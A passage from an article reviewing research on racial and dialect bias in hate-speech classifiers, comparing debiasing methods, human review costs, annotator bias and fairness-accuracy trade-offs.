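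| Training | F1 | False alarms: identity terms | False alarms: swear words | False alarms: African American English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.3 | 10.2 | 64.7 | 16.8 |
| Discounting swear words | 85.6 | 14.0 | 43.7 | – |
| Discounting dialect | 92.3 | – | – | 16.1 |
| Hardest third only | 92.6 | 6.3 | 62.0 | 13.7 |
| Corrected labels | 91.6 | – | – | 12.7 |

Discounting swear words reduced one kind of false alarm, but F1 fell sharply and the classifier flagged harmless mentions of a group more often. Training on the hardest tweets reduced false alarms on every measure reported and slightly raised F1. However, on tweets by people who had stated their race, the resulting classifier still flagged African Americans' tweets 1.8 times as often as white people's, about the same ratio as with ordinary training.

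Correcting the labels gave the best result for African American English, though by only one point. It also narrowed the gap between African American and white authors from 5.4 to 3.7 percentage points. The small fall in F1 is hard to interpret because the test set still had the original labels, so some correct predictions may have been counted as errors.

These methods offer limited help with implied bias. Zhou and colleagues also used a test set in which toxic sentences rarely contain swear words. One example is "Cheese is made by french people who smell". Discounting swear words improved F1 on these sentences, but every classifier still did poorly.

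In *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020) used adversarial training, which rewards a classifier for detecting toxicity while discouraging it from using signs of dialect. They report that this substantially reduced false alarms on African American English with little loss of performance. Zhou and colleagues describe the same gains as small.

*Fairly Accurate* (Kovatchev, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) trains classifiers to balance accuracy across dialects. It looks for models in which neither overall accuracy nor fairness can improve without worsening the other, and an operator can then choose among them. But equal accuracy doesn't guarantee equal false alarms. In the 2019 study by Sap and colleagues, African American English had higher accuracy but also far more false alarms.

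**Training on harmless identity mentions** addresses the cause of some errors more directly. Davidson and colleagues explain that Lucas Dixon and others found in 2018 that Perspective gave high scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man", because words like "gay" appeared disproportionately in the toxic training examples. Developers can rebalance the data by adding harmless examples with the same words. The model then has to use more than the group's name, which could reduce false alarms without a higher threshold.

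There is some indirect evidence that this works. In the original HateCheck tests, four systems handled harmless swearing almost perfectly but judged only 18% to 40% of harmless reclaimed slurs correctly. Sabadin and colleagues suggest that the systems had seen plenty of harmless swearing in training but far fewer friendly uses of slurs. The added examples need to be difficult, though, because a model that learns from easy ones, such as sentences about 19th-century migration, may still flag a report of an attack or a reply that quotes an insult.

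More capable models can also reduce both missed harm and wrongful flagging. In English, the larger Qwen3Guard missed less implicit hate than the smaller one and flagged less harmless text that resembled hate. Average AUC across nine languages rose from 0.65 to 0.81 with the larger model. But AUC rose only from 0.55 to 0.59 in Arabic and stayed at 0.54 in Hindi written in Latin letters, so the gap between the best-served and worst-served languages widened.

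Human review can remove false alarms if the reviewers are accurate, but it takes time. Snapchat's moderators needed 18 seconds per post. At that speed, checking the 7,609 flags at Amazon's rates in the earlier example would take 38 hours, and checking the 1,434 at Perspective's rates would take about 7. Reviewers would not see the hateful posts that the classifier missed. A platform that can pay for the work can reduce both missed hate and wrongful flags by lowering the threshold and reviewing the extra flags.

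Sending only uncertain cases to people would cost less, but a model's confidence is a poor guide to whether it is right about implied hate. Zhang and colleagues measured confidence by asking the model for a percentage, by checking how often it repeated its answer under different prompts, and by using the probability it gave to the answer word. The last method worked best. It separated right answers from wrong ones well on ToxiGen, with an AUC of 0.89 to 0.96. On *Latent Hatred*, the AUC was only 0.64 to 0.67, which means that when a right answer was compared with a wrong one, the wrong one had the higher confidence about a third of the time. A reviewer who received only low-confidence posts would therefore never see many of the model's mistakes.

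Reviewers also make mistakes. In BiasX, people who saw no explanations chose the right action for only 56% of the harmless posts that looked toxic. Sabadin and colleagues recommend that uncertain posts in poorly served languages go to reviewers who speak the language, and the same would make sense for dialects.

### Poor labels or an unavoidable trade-off?

Zhou and colleagues conclude that researchers should focus on better data instead of trying to repair classifiers trained on biased labels. If annotators label friendly speech as abuse, a classifier trained on those labels will flag it too, and these errors will count as correct on a test set labeled the same way. Some of the apparent conflict between accuracy and fairness would then come from the labels.

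An experiment by Sap and colleagues supports this view. They collected five ratings for each of 1,351 tweets under different instructions. Without information about dialect, annotators said that 42.5% of the African American English tweets could offend someone. The figure fell to 33.1% when the instructions gave the likely dialect and asked annotators to consider it, and to 30.1% when the instructions asked them to think about the writer's likely race. The tweets were identical, so the added information must have changed how people interpreted them.

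However, a lower rating isn't always more accurate. Three quarters of the annotators were white, and some may have avoided the offensive label to avoid seeming prejudiced. The debiasing study's corrected labels are also imperfect. Its researchers checked 50 of them and agreed with 84% on average. They warn against using GPT-3 this way on a real platform and recommend recruiting speakers of African American English as annotators.

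Human performance on HateCheck also suggests that the trade-off between missed harm and wrongful flagging could be smaller. On the English cases, individual annotators did much better than any of the models, though they had no more context. But the English version kept only cases on which most annotators agreed. On the French cases, native speakers scored 0.70, compared with 0.99 in English, and called 55% of the harmless look-alikes hateful, so people sometimes have trouble telling hateful text from harmless text too.

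Even with perfect labels, a classifier may not be able to be both fully accurate and equally fair to all groups. Zhong and Tandon (2024), in *Intrinsic Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoffs under Equalized Odds*, derive an upper limit on any classifier's accuracy for a given departure from equalised odds. The limit depends on the statistical relationship between the data, labels and groups, so large differences between groups can prevent a classifier from having both high accuracy and very little bias. They tested the limit on criminal justice, income and law school data, and it could be much looser or tighter for toxicity data.

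The evidence about dialect suggests that much of the unfairness comes from labels, and that better annotation could reduce it without leaving people less protected. Better annotation helps less when the text itself is ambiguous. If a dataset includes the hiring sentence without its context, the sentence can have only one label, which will be wrong for either the engineer or the manager.
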